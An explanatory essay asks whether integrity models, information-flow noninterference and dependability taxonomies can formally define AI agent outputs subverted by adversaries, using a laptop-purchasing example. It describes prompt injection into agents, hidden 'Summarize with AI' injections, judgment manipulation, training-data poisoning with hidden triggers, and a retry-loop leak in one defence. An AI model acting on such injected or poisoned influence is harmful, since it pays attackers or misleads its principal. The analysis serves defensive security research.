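# Can integrity models and dependability taxonomies express AI outputs subverted toward an adversary's goals?

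## What is a subverted output, and what would it mean to express one formally?

An AI agent is a language model that reads material, decides what to do and acts through tools such as email, payments or code execution. Its principal is the person or organisation it works for. A subverted output is an answer or action that an adversary has steered toward the adversary's goal and away from the principal's. For example, a purchasing agent might send a deposit to a thief, or an agent might recommend a worse product because the manufacturer found wording that sways the model.

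Computer science had formal language for corrupted data and failed service long before language-model agents existed. Integrity models, which security researchers have developed since the 1970s, specify who or what may change which data. Kenneth Biba's 1977 model ranks data and processes by how trustworthy they are, and David Clark and David Wilson's 1987 model allows only approved procedures to change important records. Information-flow theory describes when one input to a system can affect a given output. Dependable computing has a taxonomy in which a fault causes an error in a system's state, and the error may lead to a failure of the service that users receive. The designers of these schemes had conventional programs in mind, and it is much less clear that the schemes can describe a language model that an adversary has persuaded to serve the adversary's goals.

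### How an agent works, and how outsiders reach it

The AI company Anthropic defines agents as "models using tools in a loop". The model receives text containing the principal's request and a description of the available tools. It then writes a tool call, which names a tool and gives the values to pass to it. For example, a call might name a payment function and give a payee and an amount. Ordinary software carries out the call and adds the result to the text. The model reads the longer text and writes its next call, and the loop repeats until the model treats the task as done.

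Much of what enters this loop is untrusted content, meaning anything the agent reads that an adversary could have written, such as web pages, emails and tool results. An agent that refused all of it would be safe but nearly useless. It couldn't compare suppliers, for example, without reading what they publish.

Prompt injection is text placed in an agent's input so that the agent obeys whoever wrote the text instead of its principal. The programmer Simon Willison identified this class of attack in 2022. It works because a language model takes in the principal's instructions and the outsider's text as one sequence of tokens, or word fragments. Schneier and Raghavan (2025) point out in *Agentic AI's OODA Loop Problem* that no mechanism marks which tokens carry authority. The model may therefore follow instructions embedded in a document as if the user had given them. According to *On the Relative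 Security of Prompt Injection* (2026), the agent may then send the user's data to the attacker or take actions the user never asked for.

Some injections try to change an agent's recommendations without changing its permissions. Microsoft (2026) found companies hiding instructions behind "Summarize with AI" buttons on web pages. Clicking one told the reader's assistant to remember the company as a trusted source, or to recommend it first. Microsoft's researchers counted over 50 distinct prompts from 31 companies in 14 industries. They also described a hypothetical case, retold in The Decoder's *Some "Summarize with AI" buttons are secretly injecting ads*, in which a finance chief asks an assistant to pick a cloud provider weeks after clicking one of these buttons, and signs a multimillion-dollar contract based on the answer. The count shows that companies are trying this, but it doesn't measure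 how many purchases they have changed.

An adversary can also subvert a model before anyone deploys it, through training-time poisoning. Models learn from very large collections of text, and anyone who plants material in those collections may give the model a preference, or a behaviour that stays hidden until a particular phrase appears. Schneier and Raghavan stress that an attacker can poison the data in one year and exploit the result several years later. How reliably this works must be tested by experiment. Poisoning is distinct in principle because it can affect the agent's output even when nothing the agent reads during a task is malicious.

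### One purchase, five versions

Suppose a company tells its agent to compare three laptop suppliers, A, B and C, on price, delivery time and warranty, choose the best, and pay the deposit. Suppose also that A is the best on those criteria. The agent fetches the three brochures and price pages, writes a comparison and makes one payment. Here are five ways the purchase can depart from paying A.

| Case | What happens | Who is paid | Required verdict |
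|---|---|---|---|
| Hijacked payment | Text planted in a brochure tells the agent to send the deposit to a different account | An attacker | Flag |
| Tilted comparison | Wording in B's brochure makes B look best, though it contains no instruction and no fact that bears on the criteria | B | Flag |
| Poisoned model | Training material planted on B's behalf makes the model favour B, and all three brochures are honest | B | Flag |
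| Honest mistake | The model slips in its arithmetic and ranks B first, and nobody has steered it | B | Separate from the three above |
| Honest price cut | B's web page announces a real price cut that makes B the best choice | B | Pass |

A formalism expresses subversion if it flags the hijacked payment, the tilted comparison and the poisoned model, separates them from the honest mistake, and does not flag the honest price cut. It flags a case if its own definitions imply that something is wrong with the case. It separates the honest mistake if it describes it differently from the subverted cases, though it may well still describe it as a defect. An investigator's later judgment that B's brochure was hostile does not count, because the definitions are supposed to establish that themselves.

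Each of the two honest cases lacks one part of what makes an output subverted. In the honest mistake, B gains and the company loses, but B did nothing to bring it about. In the honest price cut, B wrote the text to win the sale, the text changed the agent's choice, and B profited, but the company wasn't harmed because it got the better deal it wanted.

Of the five, the tilted comparison and the honest mistake are the hardest for a formal definition to handle, because their outputs can be identical. B receives the same amount through the same tool call, and the written comparison could match word for word. Any check that looks only at the output must therefore return the same verdict on both. A formalism that distinguishes them has to include what the agent read, who wrote it, how the model came to be as it is, or what the agent would have done if these had been different.

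Adding the history is not enough by itself to identify a subverted output. One possible test is whether B's text changed the choice. This flags the tilted comparison and excludes the honest mistake, which came from an arithmetic slip, but it also wrongly flags the price cut. Another is whether the choice was bad for the company, which excludes the price cut but flags both the tilted comparison and the honest mistake. Requiring both conditions handles these three cases but still misses the poisoned model, in which no text from B misled the agent during the task. It also requires a specification, a statement of what counts as correct output. The company's three criteria are only the beginning of one, since they do not define how many days of delivery time a longer warranty is worth.

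The tilted comparison and the honest mistake lose the company the same money, and a check for bad purchases would help with both, but the distinction matters because the other remedies differ. Arithmetic slips will tend to scatter across suppliers, so running the comparison several times and taking the majority answer should remove many of them. Wording tuned to sway the model pushes every run the same way, so a majority vote would not correct for it. A company that knows it was manipulated can also strike B from its list, which would be unfair to a supplier that merely benefited from a mistake.

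A second worry is where salesmanship ends and subversion begins. All brochures exist to persuade, and human buyers fall for them too. The tilted comparison avoids the hard cases by stipulating that B's wording adds nothing the company asked its agent to consider. Real brochures will mix relevant facts with flattery, and a formalism that draws a sharp line through that mixture should get credit only if it provides a basis for the line.

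The tilted comparison is an idealised version of an attack that researchers already take seriously. In *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity*, Qu, Xu and colleagues (2026) call this attack judgment manipulation and distinguish it from attacks that make the agent mistake data for a command. Their examples are a shopping agent that misjudges a product after reading doctored reviews, and a paper-reviewing agent that scores a submission too highly because the submission contains self-praise. The reviewing agent makes no unauthorised tool call, so a defence that blocks unauthorised tool calls would not stop the attack.

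*Relativising Integrity and Robustness* (Dongol, 2026) shows what a formal definition can look like. It compares the system under attack with a reference system, which for agents runs the same plan with a model that never obeys untrusted content. The attacked system has integrity relative to the reference if everything it does under the attacker's influence is something the reference could also do with the same trusted inputs. Once the two systems are specified, whether the attacked system has integrity is a question of proof rather than opinion.

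### What "integrity" meant before agents

Security specialists would say that a subverted output lacks integrity, a word they have used in at least three senses. The first is the absence of unauthorised change. In a US federal glossary of the 1970s, data have integrity when they match their source documents and have not been accidentally or maliciously altered. The second is internal consistency, which in Clark and Wilson's account means that data change only in controlled ways that keep the records in agreement with one another, as when double-entry bookkeeping matches each credit with a debit. The third is external consistency, the match between stored data and the real-world facts they describe, as when the number of boxes in a stock record equals the number on the shelf.

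The tilted comparison can satisfy all three. B's brochure reaches the agent exactly as B wrote it, the agent's table adds up, and the payment matches the invoice. Every price and delivery date in the table may be true. The problem is how the agent weighed them, which can't be checked the way a stock record can be checked by counting boxes. The claim "B is the best choice" is closer to a forecast. Clark and Wilson considered forecasts of the weather and of elections, and found it hard to talk about the integrity of such data before the event. They conceded that their model might work best only where there is an external reality to check against.

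Clark and Wilson's 1987 paper argued that military security research neglected what businesses needed, and it drew enough interest to prompt a workshop that October at Bentley College in Massachusetts. *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems* (Katzke and Ruthberg, 1989) collects the results. The participants found the Clark–Wilson model a useful first approximation, neither fully consistent nor complete. Replying to critics, Clark and Wilson conceded that "framework" might be a better word for it than "model". Robert Courtney, a security consultant, asked what everybody meant by integrity, and how they could decide what to do about it before they had defined it. He thought the essential thing was "freedom from unpleasant surprise".

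The 66 participants in a second workshop, held in January 1989 at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the US standards agency, did not agree on a definition either (Ruthberg and Polk, 1989, *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Data Integrity*). Courtney and Willis Ware of the RAND Corporation proposed that a thing has integrity if it meets a prior expectation of quality that is adequate for the circumstances. Under this definition, even poor data have integrity if their users know how poor they are. One working group thought the definition too broad because it would also cover confidentiality and availability. Several participants disliked that it was all-or-nothing. Another group abandoned the word "integrity" and agreed on a formula that left the property unnamed: X has property P if X satisfies specification Y with probability Z.

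That group then drew up a grid showing which qualities, such as accuracy, timeliness and completeness, each of seven security models could represent or control. All seven could deal with accuracy to some degree, but Ruthberg and Polk note that most protected data mainly by keeping unauthorised people away from it. That is little help with a brochure the agent is authorised to read. A similar grid for agents could use the five versions of the laptop purchase in place of the qualities.

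Courtney and Ware's definition correctly classifies all of those cases except the honest mistake. The company would be unpleasantly surprised to learn the truth about the hijacked payment, the tilted comparison or the poisoned model, and would have no complaint about the price cut. But an honest mistake would be just as unwelcome a surprise, so the definition doesn't distinguish it from subversion. Hardly anyone in the 1980s would have minded, since a bookkeeper wants the books to be right regardless of who or what corrupted them. The federal glossary put accidental and malicious alteration in one phrase, and Clark and Wilson valued separation of duties, which splits a transaction between several people, because it exposes both error and fraud.

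AI agents have made the old dispute urgent again. Schneier and Raghavan explain why using US Air Force colonel John Boyd's model of air combat, in which a fighter pilot must repeatedly observe, orient, decide and act faster than the enemy. Traditional analysis of this kind assumes that the inputs are trustworthy. But an agent gets its observations from strangers, some of whom want to mislead it, and its orientation from training data in which strangers may have planted material. Schneier and Raghavan therefore call for integrity of input, processing and output. They add that an AI can interpret its inputs accurately, answer accordingly and still be fully corrupt.

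Their argument explains why familiar tools such as digital signatures fall short. A signature can prove that a brochure came from B and that nobody altered it on the way, but not how the agent interpreted it. They also want "semantic integrity", the verification of interpretation as well as data, but they don't define it in a form that anyone could check. They overstate their case when they claim that reliable systems cannot rest on unreliable foundations, since engineers in dependable computing routinely build reliable systems out of parts that fail. It is harder to say whether these engineering methods still work when the part that fails is a judgement and an adversary chooses how it fails.

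Work from 2026 has not settled on a meaning. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (2026) treats prompt injection as a breach of contextual integrity, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's term for information flows that respect the norms of their setting. This is a fourth sense of "integrity". Qu and colleagues argue that no adequate correctness property yet defines what "secure" means for an agent. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* likewise identifies the lack of a single security criterion that can be checked by proof and applied across defences. The criterion it provides concerns what an attacker can learn of the user's data, so an agent could meet it and still buy its laptops from B.

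## What does Biba's integrity model say about an agent that reads untrusted text?

Kenneth Biba wrote his integrity model for a US Air Force project to build a secure version of Multics, a time-sharing operating system. Military researchers already had formal rules about who could read classified data on a shared computer, but had given less thought to who could change it. MITRE's *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977), which sets out the model, gives the example of a database of transport routes. Many unimportant programs need to read it, and the military's logistics would depend on it in a national emergency. No single secrecy level suits this database, because everyone should be able to read it but hardly anyone should be able to alter it. Biba therefore gave everything on the computer an integrity level in addition to its secrecy level.

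Biba's model divides a system into subjects, which are active processes, and objects, such as files, which hold information. A subject can observe an object, modify it, or invoke another subject, which means asking it for a service. The model defines observation broadly, so a subject observes information if the information can affect the subject's resulting state. A language model that reads a brochure meets this definition.

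Each subject s has an integrity level i(s), and each object o has a level i(o). A subject's level depends on how far the system's owners trust its user and on the minimum privilege its job requires. An object's level depends on how much damage sabotaging it could do. Purdue University's *Integrity* lecture notes point out that an object's level can represent either its importance or the quality of its information. Both meanings matter for agents, since a brochure is low because nobody vouches for its quality, and a payment system is high because errors there cost money. Biba's levels can also include compartments, such as logistics or budget control, but the laptop purchase needs only two levels, high and low, without compartments.

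### Secrecy rules turned upside down

Biba took the form of his rules from the secrecy model of David Bell and Leonard LaPadula. In their model a subject may read an object only if the object is no more secret than the subject's own level, and may write to an object only if the object is at least as secret. Information can therefore move only toward more secret places. Biba's strict integrity policy reverses both inequalities and adds a matching rule for invocation:

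- s may read o only if i(s) ≤ i(o)
- s may write o only if i(o) ≤ i(s)
- s₁ may invoke s₂ only if i(s₂) ≤ i(s₁)

The write rule prevents direct sabotage, in which an untrusted process alters important data itself. The read rule prevents indirect sabotage, in which an attacker leaves bad data or a bad program for a trusted process to read or run. A doctored brochure is an example of indirect sabotage. The MITRE report compares direct sabotage to an assault with a knife and indirect sabotage to poison slipped into food. The invocation rule keeps a low-integrity process from getting a more privileged one to do the damage for it.

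Together, the read and write rules imply that information passing through a chain of subjects can never reach an object with a higher integrity level than the one it started from. Suppose each subject sₖ reads object oₖ and writes object oₖ₊₁, for k from 1 to n. The read rule gives i(sₖ) ≤ i(oₖ), and the write rule gives i(oₖ₊₁) ≤ i(sₖ), so i(oₖ₊₁) ≤ i(oₖ) at every step. Therefore i(oₙ₊₁) ≤ i(o₁) for a chain of any length.

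### The laptop purchase under strict integrity

Suppose the company's request, the agent and the payment system have the high level, and the three brochures have the low level. The agent can read the request, because high ≤ high. The system blocks it from opening A's, B's or C's brochure, because the read rule would require high ≤ low. The agent then has nothing to compare, so the purchase stops even though there has been no attack.

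An agent that starts at the low level can read the brochures and the request, and can save its comparison in a low file. But it can't make the payment, because that changes a high object and the write rule forbids low subjects from changing high objects. The company might split the work between a low agent that reads and a high agent that pays, but then the high agent can't open the low agent's comparison. Biba's theorem rules out all such arrangements, since any purchase in which the brochures influence the payment contains a path from low to high.

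Biba's model also restricts tool calls. Biba treated an ordinary subroutine call as two invocations, one to start the subroutine and one to return to the caller, so the caller and the subroutine each need permission to invoke the other. The invocation rule allows this only if both have the same integrity level. A high-integrity agent could send a query to a low-integrity web-search tool but couldn't receive the reply.

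Biba still recommended strict integrity over the alternatives, because it offered the most practicable protection and was fairly easy to understand. He accepted that it would be too cumbersome for some environments. It would surely be too cumbersome for a company whose agents have to read the web.

### Letting the agent read, and lowering it afterwards

Biba's low-water-mark policy drops the ban on reading low material and makes the reader pay for it. After subject s observes object o, its new level is

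i′(s) = min(i(s), i(o))

The write and invocation rules are unchanged, except that they use the subject's current level, which can fall but never rise. With compartments, the minimum becomes the highest level below both.

The purchasing agent now gets further. It starts high, reads the company's request, and stays at min(high, high) = high. When it opens A's brochure, it falls to min(high, low) = low. It stays low as it reads the brochures from B and C and finishes the comparison. When it then calls the payment function, the system refuses because the write rule requires high ≤ low. Restarting the agent restores its level but erases what it has learned about the suppliers. If the restarted agent opens the saved comparison, which is a low file, it falls to low again.

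Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) use this rule in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* to interpret a family of recent agent defences. They treat the system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions, and what the user types as high-integrity. Everything else is untrusted, including web pages, tool results, messages from other agents and the agent's own stored memory. An agent that has read any untrusted content may no longer authorise a high-integrity action. In their account, the agent needs both halves of the policy, one to record that it has read untrusted content and the other to block the action.

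This rule caused practical problems long before language-model agents. LOMAC, a security add-on for Linux, applied the low-water mark to ordinary software. Fraser (2000), in *LOMAC*, describes what he calls the self-revocation problem, and the lecture slides in UC Riverside's *Integrity* (2025) reproduce his example. A user uses a pipe to join ps, which lists running processes, to grep, which searches the list. Both programs and the pipe start at level 2. To build its list, ps reads a system file at level 1, so LOMAC lowers ps to level 1. It can then no longer write to the pipe, and the command fails halfway through. Biba had foreseen that a subject could inadvertently sabotage its own processing, with no remedy except a restart.

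Later designers tried to make the failure less disruptive. Stony Brook University's *Self-revocation Free Downgrading (SRFD)* describes a system that stops a process from opening a low-integrity file if reading it would make the process lose access it still needs. Programs handle a failed open better than a write that fails midway. For the purchasing agent, though, this brings back strict integrity, because the agent couldn't open the brochures while it still had to pay.

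Low-water-mark protection can be tolerable on a personal computer. Fraser (2001), in a second paper titled *LOMAC*, reports that he reinstalled LOMAC on his chief scientist's workstation and forgot to mention it. Nobody noticed for 11 days, although the scientist used the machine only lightly in that time. LOMAC's boundary between high and low integrity is roughly where Linux already separates the administrator's files from everyone else's, and most programs that read from the network have no reason to touch the administrator's files.

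A purchasing agent is different because its job is to take privileged actions based on what it reads from outside. The most similar program on Fraser's computer was pump, which changes the machine's network settings on instructions from a remote server. LOMAC had to exempt pump from demotion entirely, along with the system logger and the program for secure remote login. Fraser acknowledged that if an attacker compromised one of these programs while it ran at the high level, LOMAC would not stop it from harming the protected part of the system. Li, Mao and Chen (2007), in *Usable Mandatory Integrity Protection for Operating Systems*, also found that many applications would not run without exceptions. They made the exceptions narrower, so that a remote-login program could receive network traffic without being demoted but would still be demoted if it read a low-integrity file. Their own group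 needed only a few exceptions. However, exempting a purchasing agent from demotion when it reads brochures would remove the protection in the case where the company needs it.

Biba's ring policy lets any subject read anything. Integrity levels stay fixed, and only the write and invocation rules remain, so each subject must check for itself that what it reads hasn't corrupted it. An agent that browses the web and has payment authority, with no other defence, works under something close to this policy. It can finish a purchase, but its safety depends on the model's ability to resist prompt injection and other text written to mislead it.

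### What the labels reveal about the five cases

When the brochures are marked low-integrity, the low-water-mark policy refuses the payment in all five cases. It would also refuse an ordinary purchase in which the agent correctly chooses A. It refuses the hijacked payment for the right reason, because an outsider's text was about to cause a payment from the company's money.

Biba's model refuses actions on narrow grounds, so it must give the same verdict on the tilted comparison and the honest price cut. In both cases, the agent reads low-integrity material from B and then tries to pay B. The model's rules depend only on the labels and the order of reads and writes, which are the same in both cases. The model doesn't represent a page's content, so it can't record that B supplied empty persuasion in one case and a lower price in the other.

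The cases of the poisoned model and the honest mistake need a different set-up, because the brochures marked low would block those purchases whatever was wrong with the model. Suppose the company's staff compiled the supplier data themselves, in a catalogue marked high. The agent, also marked high, reads nothing marked low, so it keeps its level and pays B. Strict integrity and the low-water mark both allow the payment, whether the model favours B because of planted training text or an arithmetic error.

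The company could put the low label on the model itself. Biba counted executing a program as a way of observing it, so an agent that ran a low model would immediately fall to low and could never pay anyone. His theorem supports this label. If some of the training text came from the open web, a path leads from low pages to the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, so the weights can be no higher than low. The label would stop the poisoned model from making payments, but it would also stop every other model trained on web text. A company that marks such a model high has already made an exception to the policy, perhaps without noticing.

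Biba did not design his integrity policy to prevent accidental errors, and he acknowledged in the MITRE report that it has little effect on them. He separated external threats, which come from other parts of the system, from internal ones, which arise when a component is itself malicious or, more likely, incorrect. He left internal threats to program verification, which proves that a program does what it should, and assumed that some outside authority had already determined that each component behaves properly.

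### Why the mirror image is imperfect

The gap comes from a difference between secrecy and integrity that the reversed inequalities don't show. According to the Purdue University notes, a process cannot leak a secret without reading it, but it can introduce bad information without reading any. Keeping a secret from a process therefore protects the secret even if the process is dishonest or incompetent. An integrity rule that controls only the inputs still depends on the process doing its own work properly.

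In *Information Integrity Policies*, Li, Mao and Zdancewic give the example of a one-line function that returns the sum of two trusted numbers. If someone changed a + b to a − b, or even to a − a, the answer would be wrong, but every label would still be correct because the result depends only on trusted inputs. Such tampering doesn't harm secrecy. They observe that garbling a calculation on a secret makes the secret safer, much as shredding a document does. For code from an untrusted source, they propose marking everything it returns as tainted. Under that rule, the output of a language model whose training is in doubt would again get the low-integrity label.

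Sabelfeld and Myers (2003), in *Language-Based Information-Flow Security*, conclude that strong enforcement of integrity requires proving programs correct, which they call "often a daunting obstacle". Everyone agrees what a correct program would return for the sum, but the laptop purchase has no specification that exact, so there would be nothing definite to prove.

The three policies trust subjects in different ways. The ring policy assumes that a subject can read input of any quality and still produce good output. The low-water mark policy assumes that bad input may corrupt a subject's output, but that the subject adds no corruption of its own. Strict integrity assumes much the same and stops the subject from reading the bad input. An agent breaks the ring policy's assumption when untrusted text biases a comparison it writes. It breaks the assumption behind the other two policies when its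 model is poisoned or when it makes an honest mistake.

### Raising a label by endorsement

Defenders of the model can reply that someone with authority may let good material through. Security researchers call this endorsement, which means deliberately raising an integrity label with authorisation, usually after a check. A program might endorse data from the internet once it has verified a digital signature. LOMAC included a tool that let an administrator copy a downloaded update into the protected part of the system, presumably after inspecting it. Narisetty and colleagues allow an agent's integrity label to rise only through endorsement from a trusted channel, and Clark and Wilson's model includes a way to convert untrusted input into trusted data.

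In the laptop purchase, a procurement officer could read the agent's comparison and approve the payment. This makes the agent useful again, but the officer has to make the judgments that could not be made from the labels. The hijacked payment is easy to catch, because the officer can check the account number against the one on file. The tilted comparison is much harder to catch, because the officer has to weigh the suppliers afresh to decide whether B really is the best choice. An officer who only skims the agent's table will probably approve it, since every figure in it may be true. Under Biba's rules, a second language model could not do the endorsing instead, because it too would drop to low integrity when it read the comparison.

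The company could endorse only a few fields from each supplier instead of whole pages. Software could accept just a price, a delivery time and a warranty length, and check that each is a plausible number. That would admit the honest price cut and keep out B's persuasive wording, as long as the criteria fit into such fields. But warranties also differ in their exclusions, and an agent that needs to read those would again be reading prose that B wrote.

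Li, Mao and Zdancewic show that a system using integrity labels can detect when someone endorses data without authority, but not when an authorised person endorses tainted data. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (2026) describes one safeguard, which raises the label on an agent's stored memory only when at least two independent parties support it, for example through separate authenticated channels. This makes it harder for one adversary to pose as several witnesses. It does less against the tilted comparison, where two honest officers could read the same brochure and form the same wrong impression.

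Somebody must also assign the initial labels correctly, and Narisetty and colleagues consider this step under-specified in current agent defences. Most treat whatever the user types as trustworthy. If an employee pastes B's sales email into the request, B's wording gets the company's own high label. The low-water-mark rule then keeps the agent's label high and allows it to pay.

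## Can information-flow theory define when an attacker has influenced an output?

Biba's rules treat every read as a possible corruption, even if the material changed nothing. Information-flow theory has a more direct test: whether a different input would have changed the output. By this test, B's brochure influenced the laptop purchase if some other brochure would have changed whom the agent paid, or how likely it was to pay them.

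### From labels to noninterference

In 1976 Dorothy Denning organised security labels into a lattice, where ℓ₁ ⊑ ℓ₂ means that information labelled ℓ₁ may flow to a place labelled ℓ₂. Any two labels have a join, the lowest label that both may flow to, and a result computed from two inputs gets the join of their labels. *Attacker Control and Impact for Confidentiality and Integrity* (Askarov and Myers, 2011) uses a lattice of four labels, each pairing public or secret with trusted or untrusted. Public information may flow to secret places and trusted information to untrusted places, but not the other way round. If the company's budget is secret and trusted, and B's brochure is public and untrusted, then a comparison that uses both is secret and untrusted.

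A lattice sets out which flows are allowed, but doesn't define what counts as a flow. Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer supplied a definition in 1982 with noninterference, the property that changing one set of inputs leaves a given set of outputs unchanged. Most later work used it for secrecy, where changing the secrets must not change what outsiders see. *Design-Time Quantification of Integrity in Cyber-Physical-Systems* (Rothstein Morris, Murguia and Ochoa, 2017) applies it to integrity in systems such as water plants, where changing the inputs an attacker controls must not change critical values such as the water level in a tank.

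An agent's output is partly random, so a definition for agents has to compare probabilities. Let q be the principal's request, d the untrusted content and y an output. The agent satisfies noninterference for integrity if

P(y | q, d) = P(y | q, d′) for every output y and every pair d, d′

No agent that makes good use of the brochures can satisfy noninterference. Suppose A is the best supplier according to brochures d, and B is the best according to brochures d′, which include B's price cut. Noninterference requires the agent to pay A with the same probability a in both situations, and B with the same probability b. The agent therefore chooses correctly with probability a in the first situation and b in the second, and a + b cannot exceed 1. If it is right 90% of the time when A is best, it can be right at most 10% of the time when B is best. With a third set of brochures that makes C the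 best, the agent's average success rate over the three situations is at most one in three, which it could match by picking one of the three suppliers at random without reading the brochures.

### Explicit and implicit flows

A program that tracks influence has to catch both explicit and implicit flows. An explicit flow copies data, as when the agent takes an account number from a brochure and puts it in a payment. In an implicit flow, untrusted data determines which step the agent takes, so the result depends on the data without containing any of it. For example, if the agent pays B whenever the brochure mentions a discount, the brochure's text determines whether B gets paid, even if B's name comes from the company's own records.

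Implicit flows are hard to track while a program is running, because a step that the program skips can carry information too. Consider this short program, in which every variable starts with a trusted label:

```
payee = B
switch = true
if the brochure mentions an award: switch = false
if switch: payee = A
```

Suppose the tracker marks a variable as untrusted only when a branch that depends on untrusted data changes it. If the brochure mentions an award, the switch becomes false and untrusted. The program then skips the last line, so the payee remains B and keeps its trusted label. If the brochure mentions no award, the switch stays true and trusted, and the program sets the payee to A, also labeled trusted. The brochure's content determines the payee in both runs, so the trusted label is wrong in both.

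In *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) found the secrecy version of this flaw in CaMeL, an agent defence in which a language model writes a program and an interpreter tracks labels as the program runs. Researchers have known about the flaw since the 1970s. Garby and colleagues avoid it in LLMbda, a small programming language for agents, by stopping any run in which a branch that depends on untrusted data would write to a conversation still labelled trusted.

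A language model has no written branches for a tracker to follow. Štorek, Holzer and colleagues (2026) point out in *GIF* that any input token may influence any output token, so a cautious tracker has to mark everything the model writes after reading one untrusted page as untrusted. LLMbda does this by giving each conversation the join of the labels of all the messages sent to it, and giving each reply the conversation's label. A program can limit the spread by reading the untrusted page in a separate copy of the conversation and then discarding the copy, but the answer it brings back still has the untrusted label.

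### Permitting some influence

For an agent to complete a purchase, its designers must permit some flow from the brochures to the payment, usually through endorsement. Askarov and Myers study a checked form, in which a program raises a value's integrity label only if the value passes a test. For example, the company could endorse the agent's choice only if it is A, B or C. This blocks a payment to a thief's account, but the wording of B's brochure can still determine which of the three gets the money.

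Askarov and Myers define two quantities to describe what an attacker can still do when a program uses endorsement. Attacker control concerns confidentiality and describes how much the attacker can affect what they learn from the program. Attacker impact concerns integrity and is the set of all attacks that lead to the same trusted events, such as the same payment. A smaller set means a more powerful attacker. If every brochure B could submit leads to the same payment, the set contains all of them and B has no influence. If B's wording matters, the brochures divide into smaller sets, one for each resulting payment.

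Their integrity condition requires all attacks to lead to the same trusted events, except attacks that supply a different value for endorsement. It accepts a program that endorses an untrusted value before storing it as trusted, and rejects one that stores the value without endorsing it. It also rejects a program in which untrusted data decides whether the endorsement happens. In the laptop purchase, the condition prevents B from choosing when the company endorses a supplier but allows B to choose which supplier it endorses. The tilted comparison influences which supplier the company endorses, so it doesn't violate the condition.

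*Unifying Facets of Information Integrity*, by Birgisson, Russo and Sabelfeld, distinguishes two kinds of integrity. One requires trusted output to be independent of untrusted input, and the other requires the preservation of an invariant, a condition that must always hold. A check that the payee is A, B or C enforces an invariant, so a payment to B passes regardless of how B won the order.

### The guarantee proved for LLMbda

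Garby and colleagues prove that every program in LLMbda, including agents that write and run their own code, satisfies termination-insensitive probabilistic noninterference. This means that if two runs differ only in untrusted content, their distributions over outputs with trusted labels must be compatible. The probabilities need not be equal, because untrusted content may affect whether a run finishes.

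Let μ and ν give the probability of each visible result in the two runs. If a run might never finish, its probabilities add up to less than 1. The distributions are compatible if some distribution ω, with total probability at most 1, satisfies μ(y) ≤ ω(y) and ν(y) ≤ ω(y) for every result y. When both runs always finish, compatible distributions must be equal, which is ordinary noninterference. Otherwise, the statistical distance between compatible distributions is at most the average of the two runs' probabilities of not finishing.

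This allowance can be large. Suppose the agent pays A half the time with one brochure and B half the time with another, and never finishes the rest of the runs. The two distributions are compatible because ω can give A and B a probability of one half each. But if the runs finish 99% of the time, the distributions can differ by at most 0.01. Runs that a security policy blocks count as unfinished, so a policy that blocks many purchases leaves more room for an attacker to affect which ones go through. An attacker's effect can also accumulate over retries. CaMeL's retry loop ran outside the part of the system that tracked labels, and Garby and colleagues explain how an attacker could use repeated attempts to extract a whole secret one bit at a time.

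In LLMbda, a supplier chosen from the brochures gets an untrusted label, and a payment tool that requires a trusted payee stops the run. The programmer can endorse the choice, but this gives up the integrity guarantee for that value. The second main theorem, which allows endorsement, protects only confidentiality. It guarantees that an attacker can't use endorsement to extract secrets, whatever untrusted content they supply.

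Both theorems represent the language model as a fixed table of probabilities for each reply given each conversation, and the proofs hold for any such table. The theorems are strong because they don't assume that the model is honest or how well it resists prompt injection, but for the same reason they don't distinguish a poisoned model from an honest one.

Garby and colleagues also tested an agent written in LLMbda on the banking tasks of AgentDojo, a benchmark for prompt injection. The agent decides what to endorse before it reads anything from outside. Attacks succeeded in two of 1,296 runs across three models. Without endorsement, Qwen3.7-plus completed 30 of 48 attack-free task runs, down from 36, and MiMo-v2.5 completed 26, down from 31. The samples are small and the confidence intervals overlap, but the drops are consistent with some ordinary tasks needing untrusted data to reach a sensitive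 tool.

### Comparing an agent's leaks with a reference

Another way to relax noninterference is to permit whatever the task would reveal without an attack. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* takes this approach to confidentiality. It compares the agent with a reference agent, like the one in Dongol's *Relativising Integrity and Robustness*, that runs the same plan but never obeys untrusted content. A leak is a pair of runs with the same attacker content but different user data, in which the attacker sees different results. The agent is relatively secure if, whenever it has a leak between two values of the user's data, the reference agent also has a leak between those values.

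In one of the paper's examples, Alice lets her agent send her calendar to anyone who asks for a meeting. An attacker who plants the instruction "send your calendar" learns only what a genuine meeting request would have revealed, so the agent is secure relative to the reference. If the instruction also makes the agent send a private reset code, the agent is insecure, because no email would make the reference reveal the code. The agent violates ordinary noninterference in both cases.

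The criterion can be too lenient because the reference may use different attacker content to produce its leak. Suppose an attacker can submit one guess at a secret, and the reference replies only whether the guess is right. If an injection makes the real agent send the entire secret, the agent still counts as relatively secure, because for any two secrets, some guess gets different replies from the reference. The paper's stricter, uniform version rules this out by fixing the reference's attacker content before the secrets are known.

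Neither version covers the hijacked payment. If an injection makes the agent send a fixed sum to a fixed account, the thief receives the same payment whatever the company's private data contains, so the payment reveals none of it. The paper excludes both hijacking and probabilistic guarantees from its scope. Dongol's definition covers integrity instead.

### Measuring influence in bits

Since a useful agent has to allow some influence, it is natural to ask how much is acceptable. Clarkson and Schneider, in *Quantification of Integrity*, define two ways to measure damage to integrity in bits. Contamination is the amount of information about untrusted inputs that reaches trusted outputs:

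C = I(U_in ; T_out | T_in)

Here I is mutual information, the average amount of information that one random quantity gives about another. U_in is the untrusted input, T_in the trusted input and T_out the trusted output. Contamination has exactly the same form as a standard measure of leaked secrets, with "secret" replaced by "untrusted" and "public" by "trusted".

The other measure, program suppression, is the amount of information about the correct output that is missing from the actual output:

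PS = H(T_spec | T_impl)

H is entropy, or average uncertainty. T_spec is the output a specification requires, and T_impl is the output the program gives. Clarkson and Schneider find that suppression has no meaningful counterpart for secrecy.

Their simplest examples show that contamination and suppression are independent measures. Suppose a program should output a trusted value t. If it outputs t alongside an attacker's value u, the output is contaminated but t is not suppressed, because a reader can still find it. Scrambling t with random noise causes suppression without contamination, and scrambling it with u causes both.

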